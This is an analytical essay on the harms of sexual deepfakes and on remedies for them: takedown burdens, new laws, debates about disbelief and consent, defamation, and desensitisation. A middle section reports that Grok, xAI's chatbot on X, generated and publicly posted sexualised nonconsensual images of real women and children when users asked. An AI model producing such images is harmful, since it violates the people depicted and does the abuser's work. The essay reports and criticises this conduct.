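A victim who reports an image then has to wait for the platform to act. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of X, conducted before American law set a deadline for removal. Over three weeks, X removed none of the images that researchers reported as nonconsensual sexual content, but it quickly removed those they reported as copyright violations. The delay was evidently not technical. Copyright is an unreliable remedy for victims, however, because it usually belongs to whoever took the photograph.

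A picture that comes down can reappear somewhere else. The FTC, in advice reprinted by the Hays Post (2026), directs victims to StopNCII, a free service that lets a person make a digital fingerprint of an image on her own device. Participating platforms can then block matching copies, which saves her a lot of searching. But she needs a copy of the picture, which the girls in New Jersey didn't have, and the perpetrator can make a new fake in a few seconds. Some people also worry that someone could link the fingerprint back to them, and security researchers have studied attacks that try to reconstruct the original picture from it.

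Hilton has money and expert help, yet about three in ten of the sexual deepfakes she has found of herself remain online. With the help of Loti, a company that searches for people's faces online, she has identified more than 105,000, of which more than 74,000 have come down and about 31,000 have not. Finding and reporting all 105,000 at five minutes each would take one person 8,750 hours, more than four years of full-time work. Hilton is Loti's chief advocacy officer, and her article promotes the company's new consumer app, so she has an interest in showing that such services are effective and necessary. Most people have far fewer deepfakes to remove, but they also have no company working for them.

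People who pay for help also risk being cheated, because panic about a picture makes them easy to deceive. In October the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a service for victims of sextortion, meaning blackmail with sexual images. The agency alleges that the operator misled customers into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the operator's activities.

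*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), which deals with sexual abuse of children, says that reporting services cost platforms relatively little to maintain. It also cites the view of children's charities that it is inappropriate to leave reporting solely to victims, who may be embarrassed, afraid of the abuser or afraid of getting into trouble. A platform that relies on victims' reports saves the cost of searching for the material and leaves that work to children who may be frightened.

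### Grok puts the tool inside the platform

In December 2025 xAI introduced image editing in Grok, the chatbot built into X. Making and sharing a sexual deepfake had previously meant finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private and then posting it somewhere. On X, a user could reply publicly to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation. The user no longer had time to reconsider between making the image and distributing it.

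The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated millions of sexualised images of real people, including children, within weeks. French and Indian officials announced investigations, and the European Commission opened a formal one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Fontana and colleagues made a narrower but better documented count. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about two million conversations by repeatedly sampling Grok's public replies. They analysed 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% of these, or roughly 1,500, contained a sexualised image of a real person that appeared to be nonconsensual. The researchers had to judge consent from the conversation because they couldn't ask the people depicted. The most common requests were to make clothing more revealing or change it into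 a sexualised outfit, and 42% were to remove clothing or increase nudity.

The 3% is a share of Grok's image conversations, so like the video counts it doesn't directly measure how many people became victims. The sample also left out anything users generated in private. Still, the abuse continued throughout the study, which took place weeks after the international outcry. About 81% of the targets appeared feminine, and 23% were private individuals who had done nothing riskier than appear in a photo on a social network.

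In Grok's case, X could have prevented far more of the repair work than any victim could. It controlled the tool, could see each request and published each result. Refusing a request would have spared a woman from searching for the image, filling in a removal form and waiting for a response. Instead, X restricted image generation to paying users. According to an audit of 43 incidents cited by Fontana and colleagues, this made money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk. Capital Current reports that Musk described criticism of Grok's deepfakes as a push for "censorship".

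### What the new laws change

Laws can reduce a victim's work by making platforms respond to her, letting her sue, punishing the person who made the deepfake, or keeping the tools off the market. The table shows the main laws and what a victim still has to do under each.

| Law | Who must act | What the person depicted still has to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Prosecutors; platforms, after a request | Find the picture, file a request, complain if the platform ignores it | Crimes since 2025; platform duties since May 2026 |
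| DEFIANCE Act (US) | Courts | Identify the maker or sharer and sue | Passed the Senate; no vote in the House |
| Bill C-16 (Canada) | Police and prosecutors | Report it and help establish who did it | In force since July 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Companies that offer the tools | Nothing, if companies comply | In force since August 2026; xAI is challenging it |
| EU nudification ban | Companies that offer the tools; users | Nothing, if they comply | In force since 2 December 2026 |

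The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline should help most on large platforms that have a lot to lose. In May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, but a letter won't change what a website does if it can safely ignore it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) studied three forums where people make or request sexual deepfakes, and found that new American regulation had not suppressed the activity. One forum honoured neither copyright requests nor requests under the Act, and had no procedure for removing anything. The study appeared before the platform duties took effect, so it can't show whether they work, but it suggests that some sites won't comply voluntarily.

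A government has powers against such sites that a victim doesn't. In June the US Justice Department seized domains that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). One seizure can do more than thousands of individual takedown requests, although a site's operators may reopen under another name.

The DEFIANCE Act would let the person depicted sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of her without consent, or who asked for one and received it. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, she could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym, since suing under her own name could draw more attention to the picture. Victims now depend on a patchwork of state laws and older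 claims such as defamation.

But she would have to know whom to sue. Andrea Slane, a Canadian professor of legal studies, told Capital Current that it is hard to get a remedy through criminal law when nobody knows where an image came from, and the same problem would affect a civil case. A 15-year-old classmate is easier to identify than an anonymous stranger, but is unlikely to be able to pay $150,000.

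The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but it has since stalled in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. The House also never approved an earlier version that the Senate passed in 2024. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before it breaks in December.

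Canada chose heavier criminal penalties, with a maximum of ten years in prison for distributing or threatening to distribute intimate images, including deepfakes. Slane says the image must be realistic enough for people to mistake it for real, and worries that a label saying "AI-generated" could weaken a victim's case. The DEFIANCE Act explicitly does not exempt labeled images. That is the better rule if the aim is to protect the person depicted, since a label doesn't mean she agreed to the picture.

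### Lawful pictures and false alarms

Minnesota's law does the most for victims in principle, because it targets the tool before anyone makes a picture, but it is also the worst drafted of these laws. Masnick objects on his website, Techdirt, that the ban covers even consensual pictures. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson pointed out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photograph of herself in a sundress and asked it to put her in a bikini. xAI also objects that the law has no exemptions for medical or artistic pictures, or for political parody.

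Minnesota had a good model for its new law in an earlier one against sharing intimate pictures. The state supreme court upheld that law in 2020, partly because it required a lack of consent and protected journalism and other lawful uses. The new law has survived so far, but for a procedural reason. A federal judge refused to suspend it, criticizing xAI for waiting almost three months to sue, and had not ruled on the free-speech arguments by September. If a higher court strikes the law down, victims will lose its protection and may conclude that courts approve of the apps.

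The EU's wording avoids the most obvious of these problems. It covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). General image tools can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as detecting abuse, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). This division seems sensible, because an app meant for making fake nude images of strangers would have to close or change completely, while a company with a general tool would have to pay for better filters.

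The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Until those countries have one, the people depicted there will still have to do most of the work of repair.

Fast removal also puts lawful speech at risk. A platform that leaves up a reported picture for more than 48 hours may face FTC enforcement, while deleting a lawful one usually has little consequence for it. A cautious platform will therefore delete when in doubt, and malicious users can exploit this, as Sarkeesian's attackers tried to do with their false reports. Automatic detection wouldn't solve the problem. The AI model that Fontana and colleagues used to screen Grok's pictures flagged 2,643 conversations, but only about 1,500 remained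 after human annotation. A platform that deleted everything the model flagged would have removed over a thousand other conversations too. Human reviewers and a quick appeal would reduce such mistakes, but the platform would have to pay for both.

Some critics object to punishing people for making deepfakes at all. Lara Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University, acknowledges that deepfakes cause distress but sees "a bit of a moral panic" in the reaction. She argues that many early makers were hobbyists experimenting for their own pleasure, and that people don't ask permission before fantasising about someone. McGlynn and Toparlak reply that a file, unlike a fantasy in someone's head, can get out through malice, accident or hacking, and that victims experience its existence as a threat.

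Their reply is convincing for realistic pictures of identifiable people. The maker gives up little by not making the picture, while the person depicted can't protect herself from a leak she doesn't know is possible. Karaian's point is a better argument against treating every maker alike. A 14-year-old who made one picture and deleted it has done something wrong, but he doesn't need the same punishment as a man who spent months sending deepfakes to his former girlfriend's employer.

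## Would sexual deepfakes stop doing harm if everyone assumed they were fake?

General disbelief would make sexual deepfakes less harmful but not harmless, and some of the people depicted would wait much longer for it than others. The philosopher Thomas Wells is more optimistic. He argues that nobody will believe such pictures, because anyone can now make a convincing one of anyone else, and everyone knows this and knows that others know it too. He concludes that a picture nobody believes discloses nothing about the woman in it, so her privacy is intact and a shrug is the right response. He concedes that laws on sharing the pictures could help and that the first victims were wronged.

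He is right that the pictures are easy to make. The Michigan Law Review note *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* mentions an app that processed more than 600,000 photographs within 15 days of its launch. It is much less certain that everyone knows this, or that the harm depends on anyone being fooled.

### Who has to know that the picture is fake?

Wells's argument requires people to know what other people know, because someone can act on a picture without believing it. Suppose a head teacher is choosing between two applicants and finds a nude picture of one of them online. He is sure it is fake, but he suspects that some parents will think it is real and complain, so he hires the other applicant. The woman loses the job just as she would have if he had believed the picture. She is safe only if he also knows that the parents won't believe it.

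According to research cited in the Michigan note, most employers search the internet when hiring, are likely to reject a candidate if they find inappropriate images, and are unlikely to consider whether the images are deepfakes. Some may avoid the candidate even after learning that the images are fake.

Acquaintances can be fooled too. *There is nothing fake about the harm*, a study based on interviews with victims, quotes a woman called Taylor. Someone had uploaded deepfakes of her to a fake account on OnlyFans, a site known for selling pornography. She said that "some people actually do think that this is something I'm pursuing", and she worried about her career. Another woman, Kim, described how quickly such things get around a small town, and her mother started getting messages. Interviews can't show how many people believe the pictures, but even a few believers can do damage if one is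 the victim's boss or father.

Wells's concession about the first victims covers more people than it seems to, because knowledge of deepfakes doesn't reach every family, workplace and congregation at the same time. A woman whose neighbours still trust photographs is in much the same position as the first victims were, however sceptical people are elsewhere.

Disbelief is also hardest to keep up when a picture comes from a former partner. Suppose one in a hundred nude pictures posted by anonymous accounts is genuine, but half of those passed round by former partners are. Someone who assumes every picture is fake will nearly always be right about pictures from anonymous accounts, but wrong about half of those from former partners. Most people will realise that a former boyfriend had the chance to take a real picture, which makes any fake he produces more convincing. Newspaper readers protect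 themselves by considering a photograph's source, but here the same habit hurts the person depicted. Partners and former partners made up almost half of the perpetrators in Umbach and colleagues' survey, so such cases are not rare.

### Do people disregard a video they know is fake?

In experiments, deepfakes often still influence people who have been warned that they are fake. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before. In the first of three experiments, 75 Americans were warned that a video had been flagged as a deepfake, then watched it. It showed a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admitting that he had taken a bribe. Another 100 people watched, without a warning, a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned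 out the admission. Everyone then rated the man's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

The average rating was 0.87 among people who saw the deepfake and −0.40 among those who couldn't hear the admission. Some viewers may have distrusted the warning, but 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still judged the man guilty because of what he said in it.

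The second experiment, with 275 people, comes closest to the world Wells describes. Some participants got no warning, some got the warning about that particular video, and others got only a reminder that deepfakes exist. Instead of a deepfake, some saw a real film of an actor playing the official. The table shows how many judged the official guilty because of the video.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
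|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Reminder that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| "This video has been flagged as a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The general reminder made people more cautious, though no more likely to say that the video was fake. Their average guilt rating for the deepfake fell from 2.14 to 0.73, compared with −0.29 for people who couldn't hear the admission, so the reminder removed a little over half of the video's effect. This supports Wells, though most people who got the reminder still thought the man was guilty. Each group had only about 40 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

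The third experiment, with 223 British participants, used a different deepfake, in which a vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. Of the 30 people who had been warned and agreed that the video was fake, half still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat. Most of the 30 said they could tell it was fake from something in the video, such as a visual flaw, and only six mentioned the warning. As deepfakes improve, viewers will have fewer flaws to notice.

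Some of these results may reflect the fact that the official and the influencer were fictional. Participants may have judged them as they would characters in a film, where it makes no sense to object that the scene never happened. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out. The videos also weren't sexual, and believing a confession is different from thinking less of a woman because of a fake nude.

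Larger experiments have since produced a similar result. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman naming a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake made viewers less sure of his guilt, but they were still surer than people who hadn't seen it. In the second experiment, a voiceover told some participants that the woman was a respected doctor and others that she had convictions for fraud. The video had about half as much effect on people who got the warning and heard about the fraud as on people who got no warning and heard she was a doctor.

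The bad impression a deepfake leaves may not last, however. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, quoted in Wired's *The debate on deepfake porn misses the point* (2023), said of deepfakes that "Whether or not they're fake, the impression still lasts". Research on political deepfakes supports only part of this. According to PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations, though most of the bad feeling had faded by the end of the week. That is more encouraging for someone whose picture appears once and then vanishes than for someone whose picture comes up whenever a stranger searches for her name.

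### What would be wrong with a picture that nobody believed?

Most people would still object to sexual deepfakes even if everyone assumed they were fake. *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) found that labeling a video as fake reduced the harm people saw in non-sexual deepfakes, but not in sexual ones. If false belief were the main problem, the label should have reduced perceived harm in both.

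Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 American adults to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The scenarios varied by who made the video (a stranger or an intimate partner), what it showed the respondent doing (playing a sport, saying something or performing a sexual act) and why it was made (for entertainment, sexual pleasure or harm). Each person judged three of the 18 possible combinations.

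Only 32% objected to a partner making a sports video of them for fun. The most tolerated sexual video was one a partner made for their own pleasure, and 82% found even that unacceptable. Across all the scenarios, the most common reason for objecting was the lack of consent. One respondent called a sexual video "a violation of my body". Others worried about their reputation, and Wells could answer that this worry will fade as disbelief spreads. A few didn't mind, including one who wrote, "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok". Respondents were reacting to an imagined video, so their answers show what people object to but not how much a real one would hurt them.

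In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, philosopher Claire Benn gives a reason to take the objection about consent seriously. She argues that making a sexual image requires its own consent. People who agree to have sex haven't agreed to be filmed, which is why a hidden camera in a rented flat wrongs a couple even if nothing was wrong with the sex. Making a deepfake nude involves no sex, but the result is still an image of the woman. She is recognisable in it and the maker started from a photograph of her, so he needed her permission.

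Benn agrees with Wells that the maker of a deepfake hasn't intruded on anyone's private affairs, but doesn't think this makes the picture acceptable. Intruding on someone's privacy is also wrong because the person hasn't consented. Keren-Paz (2025), by contrast, proposes in *Pornographic Deep Fakes* using privacy law to compensate people depicted in intimate fakes. The disagreement is partly about whether privacy only means keeping facts about a person's body secret, which a fake doesn't violate, or includes some control over who gets to look at them sexually, which a fake violates even if nobody is deceived.

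Better attitudes wouldn't remove Benn's objection either, because a deepfake can wrong someone even if it shows only sex that nobody in her society disapproves of. Benn doesn't say exactly where the need for consent ends, but thinks that using a single pixel of someone's photograph for the skin colour in a sexual picture probably wouldn't require it. One of Brigham and colleagues' respondents disliked the idea of a stranger making a sexual video of them, but pointed out that nobody can stop a stranger from fantasising or drawing a picture. Realistic deepfakes of identifiable people would require consent wherever the limit was sensibly drawn, so this uncertainty matters little for most victims.

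A sexual deepfake can do damage without deceiving anyone. The argument from consent doesn't by itself show this, because Benn accepts that a person can be wronged without being harmed, and Wells could reply that a harmless wrong deserves only a shrug. But in 2020 and 2021 Patrick Carey posted sexual deepfakes of former classmates from Long Island, with their names, addresses and phone numbers, and invited other men to harass them. The Michigan note describes threatening calls from strangers, and victims who deleted all their social media or dropped out of school. The callers could use the phone numbers whether or not they believed the pictures were genuine.

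The effect also depends on who stops caring. If viewers lose interest and stop passing the pictures on, the people depicted benefit. But a viewer who thinks that a fake does no harm has less reason to avoid looking at it. Brigham and colleagues found that people were already more lenient about seeking out deepfakes. In the typical scenario, about 90% objected to making the video and 94% to sharing it, but only 53% to seeking it out. Those figures include non-sexual videos, though respondents were also more tolerant of seeking out sexual ones than of making them. Telling the woman depicted not to mind leaves the adapting to her, while viewers carry on as before.

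### Could general disbelief protect people whose real pictures leak?

If everyone assumed that nude pictures were fake, a woman whose former boyfriend posts a real one of her could say it was fake too, and people who wanted to be kind could pretend to believe her. Blackmail should also become harder, since a threat to publish a picture is weaker if nobody will believe the picture is real.

Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that such a denial would work on some people. In their second experiment, 90% of viewers who saw the real video without a warning judged the official guilty, compared with 66% of those who were falsely warned that it was a deepfake. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, a false warning made little difference, as 79% believed the real confession with the warning and 83% without it. The warnings seemed to come from a social media platform, and a woman's own denial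 may be less persuasive, especially if the picture shows her bedroom or the man who posted it is known to have been her boyfriend.

If everyone assumed sexual images were fake, a woman whose real picture was shared could pass it off as a deepfake, but she would have to keep lying, or at least keep letting people believe something untrue. That may still be much better for her than everyone knowing the picture is real. But it helps her only to the extent that people doubt the picture, and a man who secretly filmed her could use the same doubt to dismiss the real footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

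### When a court assumes that attitudes have changed

Defamation law shows what can happen when an institution acts as if people had already stopped believing such pictures or caring about them. Defamation means communicating a false statement about someone that damages their reputation. In American law a picture can count as a statement, and a convincing sexual deepfake falsely implies that the woman shown took part in the scene. Its maker knows this is false. According to the Michigan note, many victims should therefore have a good claim.

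That claim would become weaker if judges came to share Wells's view of what viewers believe. In *Byrd v. Hustler*, a Florida case from 1983, a man sued over a doctored photograph that showed him making an obscene gesture. The court agreed that the picture alone would have suggested that he had posed for it, but he lost because a caption disclosed the alteration, so there was no false statement of fact. A judge who thought that everybody assumes nude pictures are fake could treat every deepfake as if it had such a caption. If the woman's neighbours did assume the picture was fake, her reputation would suffer little, but if they believed it, she would lose her case despite the damage to her reputation.

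A court can also reject her claim even if it accepts that people believed the picture. The note distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a statement is defamatory. Under the *realist* approach, the court asks whether a substantial part of the community would in fact think less of the person, while under the *normative* approach it asks whether they would be justified in doing so. Courts have increasingly used normative reasoning to hold that falsely calling someone gay isn't defamatory, because they don't want to endorse prejudice.

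The motive is decent, but the prejudice still harms the person it targets. In a Delaware case from 1978, a prisoner complained that a news station had falsely called him an FBI informant and put his life in danger. The court rejected his claim because being an informant doesn't lower anyone's reputation among "right thinking persons". But he still had to live among prisoners, who might think less of an informant.

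The note applies the same reasoning to a woman from a conservative religious community who loses a job offer after the employer sees deepfakes of her. She explains where they came from, and the employer may even believe her, but decides that she isn't worth the trouble. A realist court would allow her claim and count the lost job towards her damages, whether or not the employer thought the pictures were real. A normative court might reject the claim on the ground that posing nude isn't shameful. The man who created the pictures could make this argument himself, even if he had meant to shame her.

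The woman has lost a salary because of what the community thinks, though the judge may be right that it ought to think differently. The man who made the pictures keeps his money, and the court loses nothing if it has misjudged public opinion. A head teacher could make a similar mistake by telling a pupil that everyone knows the picture is fake and then doing nothing about the boys passing it round.

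So far the danger in court is mostly hypothetical. Few people have sued for defamation over sexual deepfakes, and the note cites no court that has rejected such a claim on normative grounds. The judges' worry also has some merit. American law traditionally presumed that a false claim of "unchastity" damaged a woman's reputation, but made no such presumption for men, and a court that repeats this rule may seem to agree with it. One compromise is to stop presuming damage but let the woman recover money if she proves an actual loss. That is difficult to prove when employers can turn her down without giving a reason.

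Courts would do better to check whether attitudes have changed before relying on the change. In *Stern v. Cosby*, a 2009 case about a false claim that a man was gay, a federal court in New York looked at opinion polls on gay marriage. It decided that attitudes had changed too much for the law to keep presuming damage, but that such a claim could still be defamatory because some prejudice remained. Courts could treat deepfakes the same way, as long as they looked at the community the woman lives in.

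Kugler and Pace would avoid the problem by treating sexual deepfakes like real intimate pictures published without consent, instead of relying on defamation. The DEFIANCE Act is also based on consent. A woman suing under such a law wouldn't have to prove that anyone had believed the picture, or argue about whether they should have thought less of her.

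## Does growing used to abuse help its victims or only the onlookers?

Growing used to abuse helps victims only if they are the ones who feel less. People who say society will become desensitized may also mean that onlookers will stop being shocked, or that schools, police and platforms will stop treating each case as urgent. Neither makes a fake nude less painful for the girl in it, and both could leave her with less help. Onlookers are also likely to get used to the pictures before victims do, because getting used to something takes repetition and onlookers see more cases. If boys at a school make fake nudes of 20 girls in a year, a classmate may see pictures of all 20, while most of the girls are targeted once.

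### How far do people recover?

According to the hedonic treadmill theory in psychology, people return to about their usual level of wellbeing after both good and bad events. The psychologist Richard Lucas tested this with surveys that recorded how satisfied people were before and after an event. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, people got used to being married within a couple of years and mostly recovered from the death of a spouse in about seven, but on average, those who divorced or lost their jobs never got back to their earlier level.

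Disability is a hard test of the theory because the cause of the distress doesn't go away. In two national panels, happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations when people acquired a long-term disability, a moderate to large drop. The 679 such people in one panel recovered little over an average of about seven years. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimate a higher recovery of 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is. Even then, someone whose life satisfaction fell by two points would remain at least one point down. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, studied more than 3,500 Europeans and found that wellbeing fell substantially when a disability began, but they note that researchers still disagree about how much people adapt.

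A sexual deepfake is not a disability, and these averages can't predict how any one victim will feel. But they suggest that recovery is harder when the problem continues, so removing a picture that keeps turning up in searches may help a woman more than advice on coping.

Recovery also affects who pays. Oswald and Powdthavee meant their results partly for judges, who have to set damages for suffering. If a court looked only at how a woman felt on the day of the trial, she would receive less because she had recovered, perhaps after years of therapy, and the man who made the picture would pay less because of her efforts. A fairer award would cover the whole period of distress and the cost of the therapy.

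### What repeated exposure does to content moderators

Repeated abuse might dull distress or add to it. Content moderators, who review material that users or software have flagged, provide some evidence, although they see abuse of others rather than suffer it themselves. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company. Those who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, a big difference given that the average score was 10.7.

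This is weaker evidence against getting used to it than it appears, because the survey measured how often moderators saw content that they *found* distressing. Someone who watched beheadings every day and no longer minded could have answered "less than monthly" and joined the least exposed group. The result shows that people whom the work still upsets every day are doing badly, but not how many others have stopped being upset. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said that the change had improved their wellbeing.

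Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, asked instead how many hours a day moderators spent on *potentially* distressing content, and found that the hours didn't reliably predict symptoms. Most spent about four hours or less, possibly because employers limit the time, so there was little variation in hours to compare. Even so, of 166 moderators working for international contractors, 26% scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression.

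Questionnaires like these can overstate how many people are ill. In a smaller American sample, five of 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed only one of them with the disorder. The interviewers did find a current mood disorder in three of the 19, compared with none of 26 technology workers in similar jobs. Nobody had examined the moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been ill.

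Moderators can also go numb without recovering. Siasat's *The Indian women who watch Internet's worst content so AI can moderate* describes a moderator called Murmu, who eventually stopped being shocked by the images. "In the end, you don't feel disturbed – you feel blank," she said, though she still dreams about them some nights. In *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence and Bifulco, 2023), 11 interviewees who had to view sexual abuse of children described cynicism and detachment, but also intrusive thoughts, and some avoided children. Repetition can even make people more sensitive. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that softens hate speech before moderators read it, mentions experienced moderators who reacted badly to cheerful material meant to relax them.

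The same distinction matters for victims. A girl who no longer feels anything about the picture has recovered if she enjoys her friends' company again, but if she no longer feels much about her friends either, the numbness may be part of the harm.

How people cope also seems to matter. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, those who relied on avoidance, such as distracting themselves, drinking or playing down the stress, had more severe symptoms three months later. Spence and DeMarco found less distress among moderators who tackled problems directly. People who feel worse may avoid more, so neither result proves that avoidance causes the harm. But both are reasons to be wary of telling victims to put abuse out of their minds, especially when a school or platform could help them do something about it.

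Moderators bear some of the harm of protecting society from abuse, since somebody may have to look at a picture before a platform removes it. In November 2026 the Hindi newspaper Dainik Bhaskar reported on moderators who check child sexual abuse material. It said that 70,000 people in India do such work, earning 20,000 rupees a month. One moderator, who had been told that she was keeping children safe, asked why doing so had to harm her mental health.

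### What violent films did to their viewers

In *Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Violent and Sexually Degrading Depictions of Women*, the psychologists Linz, Donnerstein and Penrod (1988) tested whether onlookers who get used to violence against women also become harsher toward its victims. They had men watch two or five films over up to two weeks. Some saw "slasher" films, which mix sex with graphic violence. Others saw non-violent pornography or teenage sex comedies. The men then watched a re-enacted rape trial in what seemed to be a separate study, as did a group who had seen no films.

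The slasher films made the men less anxious and depressed as the days went by. Those men also had less sympathy for the woman in the trial than men who had seen no films, and, after longer exposure, less empathy for rape victims in general. The other films, explicit or not, had no such effect. *Techniques Designed to Mitigate the Impact of Mass Media Sexual Violence* (Donnerstein and Linz, 1986) describes a similar experiment from 1984, in which men who had seen five violent films rated the victim in a trial as less injured and less worthy than men who had seen none did. In another study from the period, women who watched slasher films also judged a victim more harshly.

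Linz, Donnerstein and Adams (1989), in *Physiological Desensitization and Judgments About Female Victims of Violence*, then tested whether the viewers' bodies reacted less. They showed 63 male students 90 minutes of scenes from either slasher films or non-violent films with sex or excitement. Everyone then watched two clips of a man attacking a woman while a monitor recorded their heart rates. The table gives the averages. Higher ratings mean more injury, sympathy or responsibility.

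| | After violent scenes | After non-violent scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, end of first clip | 72 | 78 |
| Heart rate, end of second clip | 75 | 81 |
| Victims' injury | 29.6 | 31.9 |
| Sympathy for victims | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| Attackers' responsibility | 49.7 | 45.7 |

The men who had seen the violent scenes reacted less and thought the women were less hurt, by roughly half a standard deviation. But they felt no less sympathy, and they blamed the attackers more, which puzzled the researchers. The men whose hearts reacted least weren't the ones who judged the victims most harshly, so physical habituation probably didn't cause the harsher judgments.

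The experiments are decent evidence that watching a lot of violent film can make people take a victim less seriously for a day or two. They are weaker evidence of how this happens. Sympathy fell in the 1988 experiment but not in the 1989 one, where the difference in perceived injury was barely statistically significant. The 1989 participants were students, and the researchers had excluded hostile men for safety, so the effect on the men most likely to be dangerous could be larger.

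The slasher film results are hard to apply to sexual deepfakes because a slasher film shows the victim suffering, whereas a fake nude may show a girl smiling. The finding that non-violent sex films had no effect offers limited reassurance, since the performers in those films weren't the viewers' classmates. Repeated viewing would help the girl in a fake nude only if it made viewers lose interest. According to the National Academies, repeated viewing of sexual material may have that effect, or it may leave viewers needing something more explicit to become aroused again.

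Onlookers can also learn to resist the effect. After the film experiments, the researchers showed participants a video that warned that constant exposure to violence can make people callous and corrected myths about rape. Donnerstein and Linz report that men in one study believed such myths less six to seven months later than before they took part. The follow-up compared the men only with their own earlier answers, so they might have changed anyway or remembered what the researchers wanted to hear. Still, a short lesson is easy to try, and it is meant to change the audience instead of the victim.

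### Can institutions get used to abuse?

An institution can respond less to abuse even if its staff haven't grown used to it. Suppose a police unit can investigate 20 cases a month. If it receives 25 reports, it drops the five that seem least serious. If it receives 100, it drops 80, including many that it would once have investigated. Each victim is as badly hurt as before, and the officers may be as appalled as ever.

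There is little direct evidence that schools or police now treat sexual deepfakes this way. Neglect also has causes other than familiarity. For example, the principal in Thibodaux, Louisiana, doubted that the pictures of his pupils existed.

Individual police staff get used to abuse images. Those interviewed for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* said that their distress faded with repetition, until only new kinds of material upset them. "I would happily eat sandwiches while doing it," said one investigator. This can help victims, because someone who feels sick at every picture won't get through many. But two participants were uneasy about the change, including whether it might alter their sense of right and wrong. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on the mental health of people who probe AI systems for harmful behaviour, describes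 how moderators try to stay emotionally distant from the material at work while preserving their normal reactions to distressing events elsewhere. A teacher who handles these cases would similarly need to be calm about the picture but still quick to act.

Platforms have also cut staff who respond to abuse. According to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, some of them in teams that deal with harmful content. Reports in June said it planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI. APC, which campaigns on digital rights, blames the company's AI ambitions, a more plausible explanation than numbness to abuse. Automation would also spare many moderators from looking at the material. But victims may be worse off if the software misses more abuse, or if nobody is left to help when it wrongly rejects a report.

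### When victims stop complaining

A school that counts complaints may think victims are coping when they have only given up. Suppose cases of abuse rise from 100 to 200 a year, while the share of victims who complain falls from 40% to 15%. Complaints then drop from 40 to 30, so the school's record improves.

Victims might also stop wanting anything better. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* if someone has adjusted it to what seems possible. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He argued that people with no hope of more may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is a poor measure of how they are doing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes such cases as a common reason for rejecting happiness as the measure of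 wellbeing.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum cites a woman's account of a doctor who was upset by the filthy women's quarters in her household. He assumed that the women were in constant pain, but she says he was wrong: "To those with low self-regard, neglect does not seem unjust". A girl who has grown up with nudifier apps might likewise come to see fake nudes as a normal part of school. She could honestly say in a survey that fake nudes of her hadn't bothered her much, but that wouldn't mean the school had treated her well.

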